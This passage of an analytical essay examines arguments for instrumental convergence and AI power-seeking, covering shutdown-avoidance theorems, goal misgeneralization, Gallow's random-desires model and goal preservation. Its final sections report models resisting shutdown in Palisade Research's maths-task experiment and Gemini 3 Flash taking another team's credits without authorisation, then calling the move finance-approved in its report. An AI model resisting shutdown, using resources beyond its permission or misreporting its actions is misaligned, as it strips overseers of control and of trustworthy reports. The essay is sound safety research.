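This is a good defence of counting in general, but it changes the argument for danger. The conclusion now depends on which goals are simple for a neural network to represent, and nobody knows how to work that out for the goals people worry about. One commenter asked what counting still contributes once we weight goals by simplicity. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible value for its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the true value is close to 0.6.

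Another commenter made a more serious objection to the comparison with addition. A capable AI with a strange long-term goal might give the right answers in training because it wants to be deployed. Almost any goal would then fit the training data. The addition network can't do this, since it doesn't know that anyone is training it, so its success is weak evidence about an AI that does know.

I think this is right, but it depends on whether training shapes an AI's goals before the AI understands its situation. If it does, fewer goals are possible. If the AI instead acquires a long-term goal and understands its situation early in training, good behaviour is no longer much evidence of what that goal is.

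The best case for still being worried is in the comments on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*. One commenter argued that although we don't know the right measure, friendly goals are rare under almost all of them, and a measure that made them common would need a lot of very specific information built in. The essay's author replied that of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would produce one with legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. Evolution still produces legs easily, because it selects for them.

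Training also adds a lot of specific information, and its purpose is to make certain behaviour common. So the rarity of friendly goals before training shows that training is needed, but not how often it succeeds. The essay argues that counting arguments have some value, but should count for less the further they are from how developers actually train AI systems.

That seems more reasonable than Belrose and Pope's view that they provide no evidence. Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less, but rejecting a bad argument for a high probability doesn't justify such a low one. They would need evidence about what training favours, and they offer only brief remarks about that, such as that neural networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do.

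### Goals that fit the training

Training may settle how an AI behaves in the situations it covers, much as Thorstad was presumably taught how to treat old ladies, but it may leave open what the AI will do elsewhere. Krakovna and Kramar built their theorem around this possibility, and their theorem is the best attempt so far to connect the power-seeking results to a trained system.

They begin with the *training-compatible goal set*, their term for all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was the best possible. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. Reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level are both goals that fit that training. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

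Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a state it never visited in training, where it can shut down or do something else. The agent never visited the shutdown state in training either, or any of the other states it can reach from here. So we can swap the rewards of these states without affecting anything the agent did in training, and the new reward function still belongs to the set.

In this model the agent collects the shutdown state's reward once, but can collect the reward of some other states repeatedly. Suppose it can step into a room and stay there, and its discount rate is 0.9. The discounted visits to the room add up to 10. If the reward is 50 for shutdown and 4 for the room, shutdown is worth 50 and the room is worth 40 (leaving out a factor of 0.9 that applies to both), so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutdown is worth 4 and the room is worth 500, so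 the agent stays on.

If there are *n* such rooms, Turner and Tadepalli's bound implies that at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals in the set lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine rooms, that is at least 90 per cent. The actual share can be much higher. With one room, a discount rate of 0.99 and rewards drawn evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown is best only 0.5 per cent of the time, although the bound allows up to 50 per cent.

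### The assumptions behind the shutdown result

Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions and ask for future work on how likely they are to hold. Probably the least important is that the numbers of states and actions are finite. Another is that the agent is patient enough, which is easy to satisfy if it can step straight into a room and stay there, but can fail if the room is far away. An agent with a discount rate of 0.5 that needs ten steps to get there has a discounted visit count of only 0.004, so a swap wouldn't necessarily change its choice.

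They also assume that no reward is negative, which matters because developers sometimes give an agent a small penalty at every step to make it hurry. If every state the agent can reach carries a penalty of 1 point per step and shutdown carries a penalty of 1 point once, then at a discount rate of 0.9 the total penalty for staying on is ten times the penalty for shutting down, so the agent would shut itself down. Swapping the rewards would not change this, because they are all the same.

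A fourth assumption is that the agent can't get back to any state it visited in training. Krakovna and Kramar describe this as a significant shift from the training situation. Their setting also requires shutdown to be new. If developers had switched the agent off during training and rewarded it for allowing this, they would have determined part of what the theorem leaves free to vary. The proof would then no longer apply, though training like this might still fail in unfamiliar situations. Thorstad's question about durability is therefore reasonable to ask about this theorem too.

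The fifth assumption is that the agent learns a goal at all, which for simplicity they treat as learning a reward function. Belrose and Pope doubt that a trained network would contain a separate goal that one could replace without affecting its ability to plan. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the one with the lowest score. Given more plans to choose from, the system would probably find one that fools the scorer, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating, rather than blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery.

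That is a plausible account of the hospital system, which only chooses among plans that another program has written. It is less reassuring when applied to an agent that makes its own plans over weeks and checks whether they are working. The theorem can apply to an agent with no separate goal inside it, as long as the agent behaves in the new situation as if it were maximising some reward function. But that is a strong requirement in a situation the agent wasn't trained for.

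The last assumption is that training picks at random from the goals that fit. Krakovna and Kramar describe the draw as uniform, but strictly, no uniform draw from the whole set exists unless we limit the size of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number gives another goal that fits. The proof needs only the weaker assumption that swapping the rewards of unvisited states doesn't change how likely a goal is. This is the principle of indifference again, restricted to the states that training didn't reach.

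The addition network is a counterexample to that way of thinking about training. After it trained on 992 problems, there were nearly 100 million it had never seen. A random choice among everything consistent with its training would have had about a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting each of them right. CoinRun also fits the assumption badly. An agent with random rewards on the new states would have had no particular reason to run to the end of the level. The actual agent ran there because it applied a simple rule that had worked before, although it was the wrong one.

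Krakovna and Kramar therefore improve on the earlier theorems by accounting for training, but they don't show that a trained agent is likely to avoid shutdown. If agents usually extend simple rules to new situations, we need to know which rule an agent has learned. An agent that has learned to reach the end of the level has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't get there while it is off, but one that has learned to do what its operators ask may have no such reason.

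### How training chooses between goals

Developers can influence which rule an agent learns. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that the CoinRun researchers fixed the problem by moving the coin in just a couple of per cent of training episodes. Countless strange rules would also have fitted those episodes, but the agent learned to go to the coin.

That fix works only if somebody knows which situations to add. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a more general method. It calls a goal like running to the end of the level a *proxy goal*. Ordinary training optimizes for average reward. If the coin is somewhere unusual in one episode in a thousand, an agent that always runs to the end of the level loses very little reward on average, so training puts little pressure on it to change.

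The alternative is to minimise the agent's worst *regret*, which is the gap between the reward it gets in a situation and the most it could have got. An agent that ignores the coin has a large regret in the unusual episode, however rare that episode is. The paper proves that, with idealised training, this objective guarantees that the agent will not learn a proxy goal that makes it misbehave, whereas maximising average reward does not. In experiments, current versions of the method still sometimes produced agents that pursued the wrong goal, but less often than ordinary training did. More advanced versions did so even less often.

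So two training methods can give different results even when the same goals fit most of the training situations, and counting the goals that fit can't reveal this difference. The guarantee is also limited because a method that searches for the worst case can find it only among the situations it can produce. A simulated game can put a coin anywhere, but it would be much harder to simulate every situation in which an AI might have a real opportunity to take power.

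Results like these are more useful for predicting what a particular system will do, but they aren't evidence for instrumental convergence as Bostrom meant it. Tarsney points out that a result which relies on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment gives only limited support to a claim about a wide range of goals and environments. For example, a theorem about agents trained to minimise regret would apply only to agents trained that way.

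## Gallow's model of an agent with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024), Gallow assumes as little as possible about what an agent wants. Gallow treats the agent's desires as a random draw from all possible desires, and asks whether instrumental rationality alone makes some choices more likely than others. Gallow has doubts about this starting point, since an intelligent machine might have no desires at all, and training it for a task might well give it a desire to do that task. But Gallow grants the assumption because Bostrom's argument needs an agent whose goals are unpredictable unless someone designs them carefully.

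### Worlds and desires

In Gallow's model, a *world* is a complete way things could turn out, for all the agent knows. The agent's desires give each world a utility, a number that is higher the more that world would satisfy them. Each act gives every world a probability, and the agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

Anyone modeling a decision has to choose how much detail a world includes. In what Gallow calls a *small world* decision, two different acts could lead to the same world. In a *grand world* decision, each act leads to its own set of worlds, for instance because every world includes a record of what the agent did. Suppose an agent that wants digits of pi could keep calculating or take a break to turn people into computers. If worlds include only the final number of digits, the model can't represent an agent that would dislike taking the break. Gallow uses grand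 worlds to avoid ruling out such an agent, and notes that Benson-Tilsen and Soares, and Turner and colleagues, start from small worlds.

The level of detail in a decision can affect whether an act is ever the best one. For example, an agent might have a row of buttons, each certain to bring about a particular world, and one more button that picks a world at random. In a small world decision, the random button is never better than all the others, because the agent could press the button for its favourite world. In a grand world decision it can be better, because the agent might enjoy a surprise.

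Gallow calls the agent's desires "sampled randomly" if our beliefs about them meet three conditions:

- **Equal expectation.** We expect every world to satisfy the agent's desires to the same degree, on average.
- **Symmetry.** A world is as likely to be better than that average by a given amount as to be worse than it by the same amount.
- **Independence.** Learning how much the agent likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much it likes any others.

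Because Gallow assumes a finite number of worlds, it is easy to find a probability distribution that meets all three conditions, even if the possible desires are unlimited. One way is to draw each world's number separately from the same bell curve. A reader of an early draft had suspected that no such distribution existed.

Gallow draws the agent's desires at random but not the decisions it faces, because there is no obvious way to assign probabilities to all possible decisions. Some of the results therefore hold for all decisions, while others depend on the details of the particular decision.

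### The five propositions

1. If two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour one of them and infinitely many favour the other.
2. In a grand world decision, every act is better than all its alternatives for infinitely many possible desires.
3. If the agent's desires are random, it is as likely to prefer act A to act B as to prefer B to A.
4. If the numbers for all worlds also follow the same bell curve, then in a grand world decision the agent is more likely to choose an act the less that act leaves to chance.
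5. If the agent's desires are random, then in a grand world decision with *n* acts it chooses any given act with a probability of at least 1/2^(*n*−1).

Propositions 1 and 2 are about which desires are possible, so they don't count against a thesis about what agents are likely to do. Gallow calls them warm-up exercises.

Proposition 3 holds for any one-off decision, with small or grand worlds, whatever the acts are and however complicated their consequences. The basic idea of Gallow's proof is that every set of desires has an equally likely mirror image, in which worlds above the average fall equally far below it, and vice versa. If an agent prefers A to B, an agent with the mirror-image desires prefers B to A.

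In a grand world decision, the probability that a random agent chooses any particular act is therefore at most one half. To be chosen, an act has to beat every alternative, and it has only an even chance of beating any one of them.

Proposition 5 sets a minimum probability that the agent chooses any given act. This minimum falls quickly as the number of acts grows, from 25 per cent with three acts to 12.5 per cent with four and 1/512, or about 0.2 per cent, with ten. A minimum that low is compatible with the agent almost never choosing a particular act.

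### Leaving less to chance

The first bias Gallow finds is towards acts with predictable consequences. If an act could lead to many different worlds, its expected utility averages over good and bad ones, so it is usually close to the average. An act that is certain to lead to one world can be very good or very bad, so it is more likely to be the best option and also more likely to be the worst.

Gallow measures an act's predictability by squaring the probability it gives each world, adding up the squares and taking the square root. The result is 1 for a certain outcome, 0.71 for a coin toss between two worlds, and 0.5 for an even spread over four. Suppose an agent can choose between one act with a certain outcome and two acts that each spread probability evenly over their own four worlds. Under the assumptions of Proposition 4, the agent chooses the certain act about 40 per cent of the time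 and each of the others about 30 per cent. Gallow's own example gives similar figures of 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

It isn't clear that this bias favours anything on Bostrom's list. An agent that makes itself more intelligent may not know what it will choose afterwards, so cognitive enhancement could leave more to chance. Staying alive could too, if the agent is likely to disrupt the world in new ways. A world without people might be more predictable, but a plan to eliminate them could depend on their responses, which would be hard to predict.

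Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, because they like round numbers, but they are still very unlikely to pick 500,000,000.

### Keeping desires unchanged

Gallow does find some support for one item on Bostrom's list. Suppose an agent will soon choose between two prizes, *a* and *b*, and can change its desires before then. If it changes them, it will certainly choose *a*. If it keeps them, it will choose whichever prize it now prefers.

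If the agent cares only about the prize, changing its desires can't help. It does worse by changing if it prefers *b*, and equally well if it prefers *a*. In the grand world version, the agent may also care whether its desires change, and might even want them to. But changing them leads to only one world, while keeping them lets the agent choose the better of two. If the values of all three worlds follow the same bell curve, each is equally likely to be the best, so the agent keeps its desires two times in three. If it couldn't predict which prize it would choose after the change, it would keep them about 70 per cent of the time.

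This result covers a simple kind of decision, and Gallow expects it to carry over to many others but not all. In one exception, an agent's only goal is to press the left-hand button as often as possible, but pressing it changes the goal to pressing the right-hand button. Pressing the right-hand button changes the goal back. The agent can't press the left-hand button even once without changing its goal, so the best way to achieve its original goal is to change it.

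### Keeping choices open

Gallow considers two views of how a rational agent plans ahead when a decision has several stages. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it would choose later and takes that as given when it decides what to do now. A *resolute* agent picks the best *contingency plan*, which specifies what it will do at every choice it may face, and sticks to it. An agent that can bind itself to a plan in advance, as Ulysses did by having himself tied to the mast, behaves like a resolute one.

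The two can behave very differently. Suppose a predictor who is never wrong has studied an agent that wants only paperclips. Tomorrow the agent can hand over one paperclip or keep it. If the predictor foresaw that the agent would hand it over, the agent already has an extra 100 paperclips. Today the agent can give up 90 paperclips to stop the predictor from revealing the prediction.

Gallow supposes that the agent treats its own choices as evidence of what the predictor did. If the agent knows the prediction, it has no reason to give up a paperclip, so it will keep the paperclip, and the predictor will have foreseen this and given the agent nothing. A sophisticated agent therefore gives up the 90 paperclips, hands over one more tomorrow, and ends up with 9. A resolute agent plans to hand over one paperclip, does so even after learning the prediction, and ends up with 99.

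Both kinds of agent are biased towards keeping their choices open. In Gallow's game *Take or Wait*, the agent sees a new prize each day and can take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. Suppose there are five prizes and the agent must take the fifth if it reaches it. It has five plans, one for each prize. If the value of every outcome follows the same bell curve, each plan is equally likely to be the best. Four of the five begin with waiting, so a resolute agent waits on the first day with probability 4/5. A sophisticated agent waits just as often, because it compares the first prize with the best of the other four.

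With 100 prizes, the agent waits on the first day 99 per cent of the time, which meets even the threshold of about 90 per cent in LessWrong's definition of convergence. Waiting is therefore both "more likely" and "likely" in this case, though Gallow is right to warn against confusing the two.

### Russian roulette

Gallow denies that a bias towards keeping choices open is a bias towards survival. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Every plan except taking the safe option immediately begins with a round of roulette, so Gallow concludes that a resolute agent which is equally likely to choose any plan will probably play. Gallow thinks a sophisticated agent will probably play too, though it is somewhat more likely to take the safe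 option than a resolute agent is.

A simpler version of the game shows that the model treats each way of dying as just another world, which the agent is as likely to like as to dislike. If the agent can play only once, it has two options, and Proposition 3 implies that half of all random agents will pull the trigger. If those that survive can play a second time, and the value of every ending follows the same bell curve, about 64 per cent will play the first round.

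The example shows that an agent can be biased towards later choices without being biased towards survival. But it depends on a safe option that leaves the agent with nothing more to decide, and staying alive usually leaves an agent with more to decide. Suppose instead that the safe option and surviving one round of roulette each lead to a choice among 100 prizes, with no prize in both sets. Roughly three-quarters of random agents would then take the safe option, because agents that die don't get to choose a prize. Gallow is right that whether an agent tries to survive depends on the decision it faces, but decisions that favour survival seem much more common than games like this one.

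The bias towards keeping desires doesn't imply a bias towards survival either. In the online discussion of Gallow's draft, Evan R. Murphy asked whether an agent that wants to preserve its goal must also want to stay alive, since a dead agent has no goal. Gallow replied that an agent that dies has not retained its desires, but has not changed them. Gallow's result is only that agents tend not to want their desires changed. An agent's desires can also be satisfied after it dies, just as a person can want things to happen after their own death.

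### Whole plans and first steps

Gallow posted the draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, on LessWrong in June 2023. The most important objection came from Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher who had worked on a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He initially complained that the decisions in Gallow's model included nothing like acquiring resources or improving technology. Such actions are meant to put an agent in a better position later, but an agent making a one-off decision has no later decisions to prepare for.

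Gillen suggested a different model, in which the world is a list of 1,000 numbers and the agent can make small changes to them over a million time steps. The agent can also spend time developing technology that makes its later changes larger. Gillen expected that for the vast majority of random goals, the agent would do best to develop the technology early.

Gallow answered that the aim was to prove something about every decision rather than about one model. A resolute agent chooses a whole plan at the start, so Proposition 3 applies to plans as well as single acts. For any two contingency plans, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. When a commenter asked whether almost every goal would favour self-preservation, Gallow replied that, given a plan that preserves the agent's life and a specific alternative, an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either.

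Gillen accepted the mathematics but argued that it addresses the wrong question. Convergence is about how likely the agent is to start by improving technology, and many plans can share that first step. An agent may be equally likely to prefer either of two plans, one consisting of a million small changes and the other of one improvement in technology followed by 999,999 larger changes. Almost all of the *best* plans could still begin with improving technology.

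*Take or Wait* shows that Gillen is right about this. Given any two of the five plans, such as taking the first prize and waiting for the third, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, as Proposition 3 implies. Yet it waits on the first day with probability 4/5, because four of the five plans begin with waiting. With a million prizes, the agent would almost always wait, and Proposition 3 would still be true.

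Gallow makes the same observation when discussing the game, so Gillen's objection doesn't refute the paper. But the objection does mean that Proposition 3 can't show that agents lack a bias towards survival or resources. To show that, Gallow would have to compare all the plans that begin by protecting or acquiring something with all the plans that don't.

In reply to Gillen's technology example, Gallow suggested how such a comparison might go. More plans may begin with gaining power, which makes that first step more likely. But the consequences of those plans may be less predictable, which makes it less likely. Gallow had no idea which effect would be larger in Gillen's model.

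We can modify *Take or Wait* by replacing each of the last four prizes with a sealed box that is equally likely to contain any of four things, with different things in each box. If the values of all the possible outcomes follow the same bell curve, the agent now waits on the first day about 69 per cent of the time, down from 80. Making the boxes less predictable can't bring this below 50 per cent, because the first prize still has only an even chance of beating any one box. The uncertainty therefore weakens the bias towards waiting but can't reverse it in this game, though it could in a game where both first steps led to several plans.

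Gillen then proposed a version of the technology example in which neither of these effects applies. Everything is predictable, and the agent has the same number of actions whether or not it improves its technology. The improvement lets the agent change a number by 0.1 at a time instead of 0.01. Gillen still expected most random goals to favour the technology. Gallow did not respond to this version in the discussion.

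### When similar worlds have similar value

Whether Gillen is right about that version depends on what "random" means, as a smaller example shows. An agent stands at 0 on a line and will take two steps, each to the left or right. Before it starts, it chooses between ordinary shoes, which carry it one metre per step, and a machine, which carries it ten metres per step. With either choice, it has four possible sequences of steps.

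Suppose, as Gallow's independence condition requires, that knowing how much the agent likes one sequence doesn't help us predict how much it likes another. If all eight sequences are equally likely to be its favourite, it chooses the machine half the time, so the extra distance is no advantage.

Suppose instead that the agent cares only about where it ends up, and that places close together are worth almost the same to it. In ordinary shoes it can end up at −2, 0 or 2, which it values almost equally. With the machine it can end up at −20, 0 or 20. If the two distant places and the area around 0 are equally likely to be its favourite, the machine is clearly better two-thirds of the time. In the remaining third, the choice between the shoes and the machine makes almost no difference.

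Gillen suggested drawing the agent's goals from a *Gaussian process*, which generates random functions that can give neighbouring points similar values. Gillen described this as similar to Gallow's assumption, but the difference matters a great deal. When nearby places have similar values, larger changes are useful because they let the agent reach places with different values. If every sequence of changes has its own unrelated value, the technology gives the agent no advantage.

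Other readers of *Instrumental Convergence?* objected to the independence condition itself. One expected worlds that share features to have related values, and another thought that real agents would violate the condition very strongly. This is a serious problem for the model because Bostrom's examples of goals, such as making paperclips or calculating pi, all violate the condition. An agent that wants only paperclips values two worlds equally if they contain the same number of paperclips, however much they differ in other ways. In the appendix, Gallow assumes that the possible values form a continuous range, so a random draw has zero probability of giving two worlds exactly the same value. The model therefore gives zero probability to an agent that cares only about the number of paperclips.

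Gallow's Proposition 3 does not depend on independence. It still holds if similar worlds have similar values, as long as every set of desires is as likely as its mirror image. Proposition 5, however, can fail when similar worlds have similar values. Suppose an agent can set a room to 18, 20 or 22 degrees, and we know only that it likes either warmth or cold. It will never choose 20 degrees, even though Proposition 5 would give that option a probability of at least 25 per cent.

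Gallow agreed that the probability distribution over desires was the place to object, since the rest of the model was standard expected utility theory, but asked objectors to name a better distribution. Bostrom's defenders say that an agent's goals are likely to favour acquiring resources, and Gallow asked what "likely" meant if it didn't mean likely under this distribution. Gallow had chosen the most natural distribution available, hoping to be charitable to the thesis.

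That request is fair, but a Gaussian process only partly meets it, because anyone who uses one still has to decide which worlds count as similar and how quickly the similarity fades with distance. In the line example, if places 20 metres apart were also worth nearly the same, the machine would matter very little. Another reader thought that only the training process could supply a distribution that wasn't arbitrary, which leads back to the problem of finding the right measure over goals. The right distribution is hard to name, but that doesn't make independence a neutral choice. Someone who knows nothing about which worlds an agent likes can still expect it to feel much the same about two worlds that differ by one grain of sand.

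### Turner's earlier result about histories

Turner had already found that instrumental convergence disappears when an agent's goal can give any value to each complete history of its actions and observations. This result appears in *When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings Have Convergent Instrumental Incentives* (2021), which considers agents whose preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) axioms of expected utility theory. When goals are this unrestricted, we can't predict anything about what an agent will do just from knowing that it is coherent.

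The reason is the same as in the objection about an action log. If the agent always has the same number of actions to choose from, each first action begins the same number of histories.

We can turn *Take or Wait* into a game of this kind without changing the prizes. After the agent takes a prize, it must press one of two useless buttons on each remaining day, up to and including the fourth, and its desires can depend on which buttons it presses. There are now 16 histories, and eight of them begin with taking the first prize. If the values the agent assigns to the histories are independent and follow the same bell curve, it waits on the first day only half the time, down from 80 per cent.

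Gallow's grand worlds are close to Turner's histories, because they record what the agent did as well as how things turned out. So it was already known that a bias towards power can vanish when goals range freely over such things. Gallow's bias towards keeping choices open was also familiar in outline from the theorems of Turner and colleagues, which compare how many final patterns an agent can still reach. This bias survives in Gallow's model because some acts end the agent's choices, whereas an agent in Turner's setting always has another action to take.

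Gallow's treatment of uncertainty is more original. Small differences in probability can stop the theorems of Turner and colleagues from applying, while Gallow's propositions cover acts with any probabilities. Gallow also shows how a bias towards keeping desires can arise even when an agent might like the idea of changing them.

Turner and Gallow draw different conclusions about which goals to study. Turner took the result as a reason to look at narrower classes of goals, such as those that depend only on the state of the world, for which convergence can return. Gallow uses the more detailed worlds because a real agent might care how it gets what it wants. That is a good reason to allow such desires, but not much of a reason to give every detail of a history its own independent value, since an agent's dislike of taking a break on Monday is evidence of how it would feel about taking one on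 Tuesday.

### Does rationality require keeping a goal?

Gallow thinks the most plausible item on Bostrom's list is keeping one's desires unchanged. Southan, Ward and Semler reject this item. The usual argument for it, as *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* describes it, is that an agent trying to maximise a utility function will never knowingly change that function, because it would then stop maximising the original one.

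*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* distinguishes *means-rationality*, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, which is choosing those ends for good reasons. Bostrom's thesis is about means-rationality, because it is meant to apply to agents with almost any goal. Southan, Ward and Semler argue that an agent doesn't violate means-rationality by abandoning its goal. Before the agent abandons the goal, it hasn't failed to achieve it. Afterwards, the goal is no longer its own, so the agent doesn't have to take any means to achieve it.

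One of their examples is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she decides to abandon this goal, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. She never turns down cake while she has the goal of eating it.

The obvious reply is that Ronya makes her mistake on Monday night. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* developed this reply with another example, slightly simplified from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal and never finish the wall, but she doesn't press it. According to the critic, she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and fails to do something necessary for that.

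Southan, Ward and Semler call this the *delay objection*. They agree that an agent is normally irrational if it ensures now that it will later lack the means to its goal. Marian would be irrational to throw away her paint on the first day, for example, even if she didn't need it until the second. But they make an exception when the means the agent gives up is the goal itself. If Marian drops her goal of painting the wall, she no longer has that goal by the time the wall is left unfinished, so she never fails to achieve a goal she has at the time.

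The critic answered that an agent is means-irrational if it doesn't take the necessary means to its goal, not merely if it fails to achieve the goal, since people can fail through bad luck. For Marian, keeping the goal is one of the necessary means. This seems right if her goal is for the wall to be blue. The wall will stay unpainted whether she throws away the paint or gives up the goal, and on the first day she can foresee that either would have this result.

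Another commenter, Petr, thought the argument worked only for very short-sighted agents. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible over its lifetime has a reason to care whether its goal changes, because after a change it would stop making them, while an agent that wants as many as possible at the next step has no reason to care what happens to its goal afterwards. Southan replied that the argument doesn't depend on how far ahead an agent looks. The agent can foresee that the old goal will go unachieved, but also that this won't matter once it no longer has that goal.

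The disagreement is about which values an agent should use to judge the future. Suppose an agent makes 10 paperclips a day for 10 days, but could change its goal after the first day and bake 10 cakes a day instead. There are at least two ways to score the result:

| How the agent scores each day | Keeps making paperclips | Switches to cakes |
|---|---|---|
| By the goal it has now | 100 | 10 |
| By the goal it will have on that day | 100 | 100 |

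An agent that scores every day by its present goal has a strong reason to keep that goal, while one that scores each day by whatever goal it has at the time is indifferent between keeping its goal and switching. But if the second agent could bake 20 cakes a day, switching would be worth 190, so it would have a reason to switch. One commenter pointed out that such an agent would want to give itself goals that were very easy to achieve.

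Southan rejected this as a description of the argument, which is only that agents wouldn't be irrational if they changed their goals, not that they have any reason to. On this view, giving up a goal needn't satisfy anything, but it doesn't frustrate anything either. That position is consistent, but it requires scoring the future in a way that ignores the failure of abandoned goals and gives no credit for the success of new ones. It is hard to see why means-rationality would demand or even permit this, unless having a goal involves less than most people assume.

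Seth Herd, another commenter, similarly argued that telling an employer you have a goal of finishing a report, when you have no desire to finish it, would be more of a lie than a goal. We normally expect an agent with a goal to do what will achieve it, and such an agent would avoid giving the goal up. Southan agreed that this issue needed more work and was writing another paper about it. Southan also conceded that "timing problem" was a poor name. The argument had changed during peer review, but its authors kept the title because they worried that the journal would treat a retitled paper as a new submission.

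The argument affects only the claim that every instrumentally rational agent must judge the future by its present desires. Gallow's agent is assumed to judge whole worlds that way, so the result that it tends to keep those desires is unaffected. Southan accepts that preserving a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it and is usually rational, and denies predicting what agents will do.

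A commenter suggested that developers are likely to build AI systems that judge the future by their current values, partly because people roughly do this and current systems seem to as well. Southan found this plausible, but pointed out that the argument then relies on assumptions about how people will build AI, and not on instrumental rationality alone. Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a conclusion that would hold even for a superintelligence unlike anything we know.

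## What tests of language models can settle

Gallow ends the introduction to *Instrumental Divergence* by saying that understanding the dangers of AI requires "less speculation and more careful empirical work". Thorstad also wants much more evidence about real systems. The obvious systems to study are large language models, which companies train first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks.

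Thorstad ran a small test on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Asked to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, GPT-4o listed some sensible strategies. Thorstad then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, like Stuart Russell's imaginary system. GPT-4o answered that it wouldn't, because its goal would be to save lives and not to cause unnecessary harm. Thorstad also asked about collecting keys and ignoring the chests, as an agent in a simple game had learned to do. GPT-4o rejected that too, because only opened chests score points.

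These answers are evidence against the old worry that a machine would follow a crude instruction literally because it didn't understand what people meant. They are much weaker evidence about what a model would do. Thorstad's question named the harmful plan, whereas an AI at work would have to recognise the harm in a plan of its own. GPT-4o also gave up nothing by refusing, since it had no laboratory and no cancer research to finish. And it objected to hoarding keys because that is a poor way to score points, not on moral grounds, which is the kind of reasoning from goals to means that Bostrom's argument relies on.

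What a model writes can also differ from what it does. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) describes a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Flash took credits from another team's budget without authorisation, then called this a "finance-approved credit transfer" in its final report. The paper doesn't treat such mismatches as proof of deliberate deception, but anyone who read only the model's report would have been misled. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies and recommends that tests for deception look at models' behaviour before their descriptions of themselves.

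### Three explanations for the same behaviour

Suppose a model is halfway through a job when it learns that it will soon be shut down, and it prevents the shutdown. There are at least three possible explanations:

- **Reasoning from a goal to a means.** The model works out that it can't finish the job while it is off, and acts for that reason.
- **Training that rewards finishing.** Developers rewarded the model for completing tasks, so it learned to get past interruptions, and it treats a shutdown notice like any other error message.
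- **Imitation of human text.** The model learned from text that includes many stories about machines that won't let anyone switch them off, and it behaves like the machines in the stories.

Reasoning from a goal to a means would support instrumental convergence most directly, because it is the process Omohundro and Bostrom describe. A habit of finishing tasks would partially support it. If companies trained AI systems for thousands of different tasks and most of the systems learned to resist interruption, many agents with different goals would pursue the same means. But this would result from how companies train AI, and it might not hold for a superintelligence built in another way. Imitation would not support the thesis, though a model that imitated a power-hungry machine could still do harm.

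Researchers can try to separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time:

| Change to the test | Reasoning from a goal | Habit of finishing | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting shutdown no longer helps with the job | Model stops resisting | Model may still resist | Depends on how the scene reads |
| Shutting down would help with the job | Model shuts down | Model may still resist | Depends on how the scene reads |
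| The wording becomes more dramatic | Little change | Little change | Possibly a large change |
| The model learns from fewer stories about hostile machines | Little change | Little change | Model resists less |

The pi machine facing a faster replacement is an example of the second row.

The explanations can also be true together. Rewarding a model for success may teach it to plan, and a habit that adapts to whatever would work in a new situation is hard to tell apart from reasoning.

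### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

The best-known shutdown experiment is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes it in detail. The researchers gave 13 leading models a list of maths problems, which the models fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, the models received a warning that running the command again would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

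The models' resistance to shutdown depended heavily on their instructions. When the researchers told them to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its current task reduced the figure to 67 per cent. Telling it that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction" reduced it to 2 per cent.

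Google DeepMind's interpretability team then found that unclear instructions explain much of the resistance. When a model is told both to finish a list of problems and to accept a shutdown, it's unclear which instruction takes priority. The team made the priority clear and told three leading models that complying meant requesting the next problem. Resistance disappeared, even when the team said it would wipe the model and replace it with a more capable one. The models also complied when the shutdown came after they had finished the task.

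This is good evidence that the models' resistance didn't come from a general desire to survive. It is also some evidence against imitation, since a threat to wipe and replace a model sounds more like science fiction than the original notice did.

It isn't evidence against Omohundro's argument, however, because his chess robot has no separate desire to survive either. Ambiguity can explain why a model prioritised the maths problems over the shutdown request, but to explain why it then interfered with the shutdown, we also need the fact that being shut down would have stopped it from finishing. Developers often reward models for solving maths problems, so the experiment can't show whether the model reasoned that it had to avoid shutdown to finish or had a habit of finishing.

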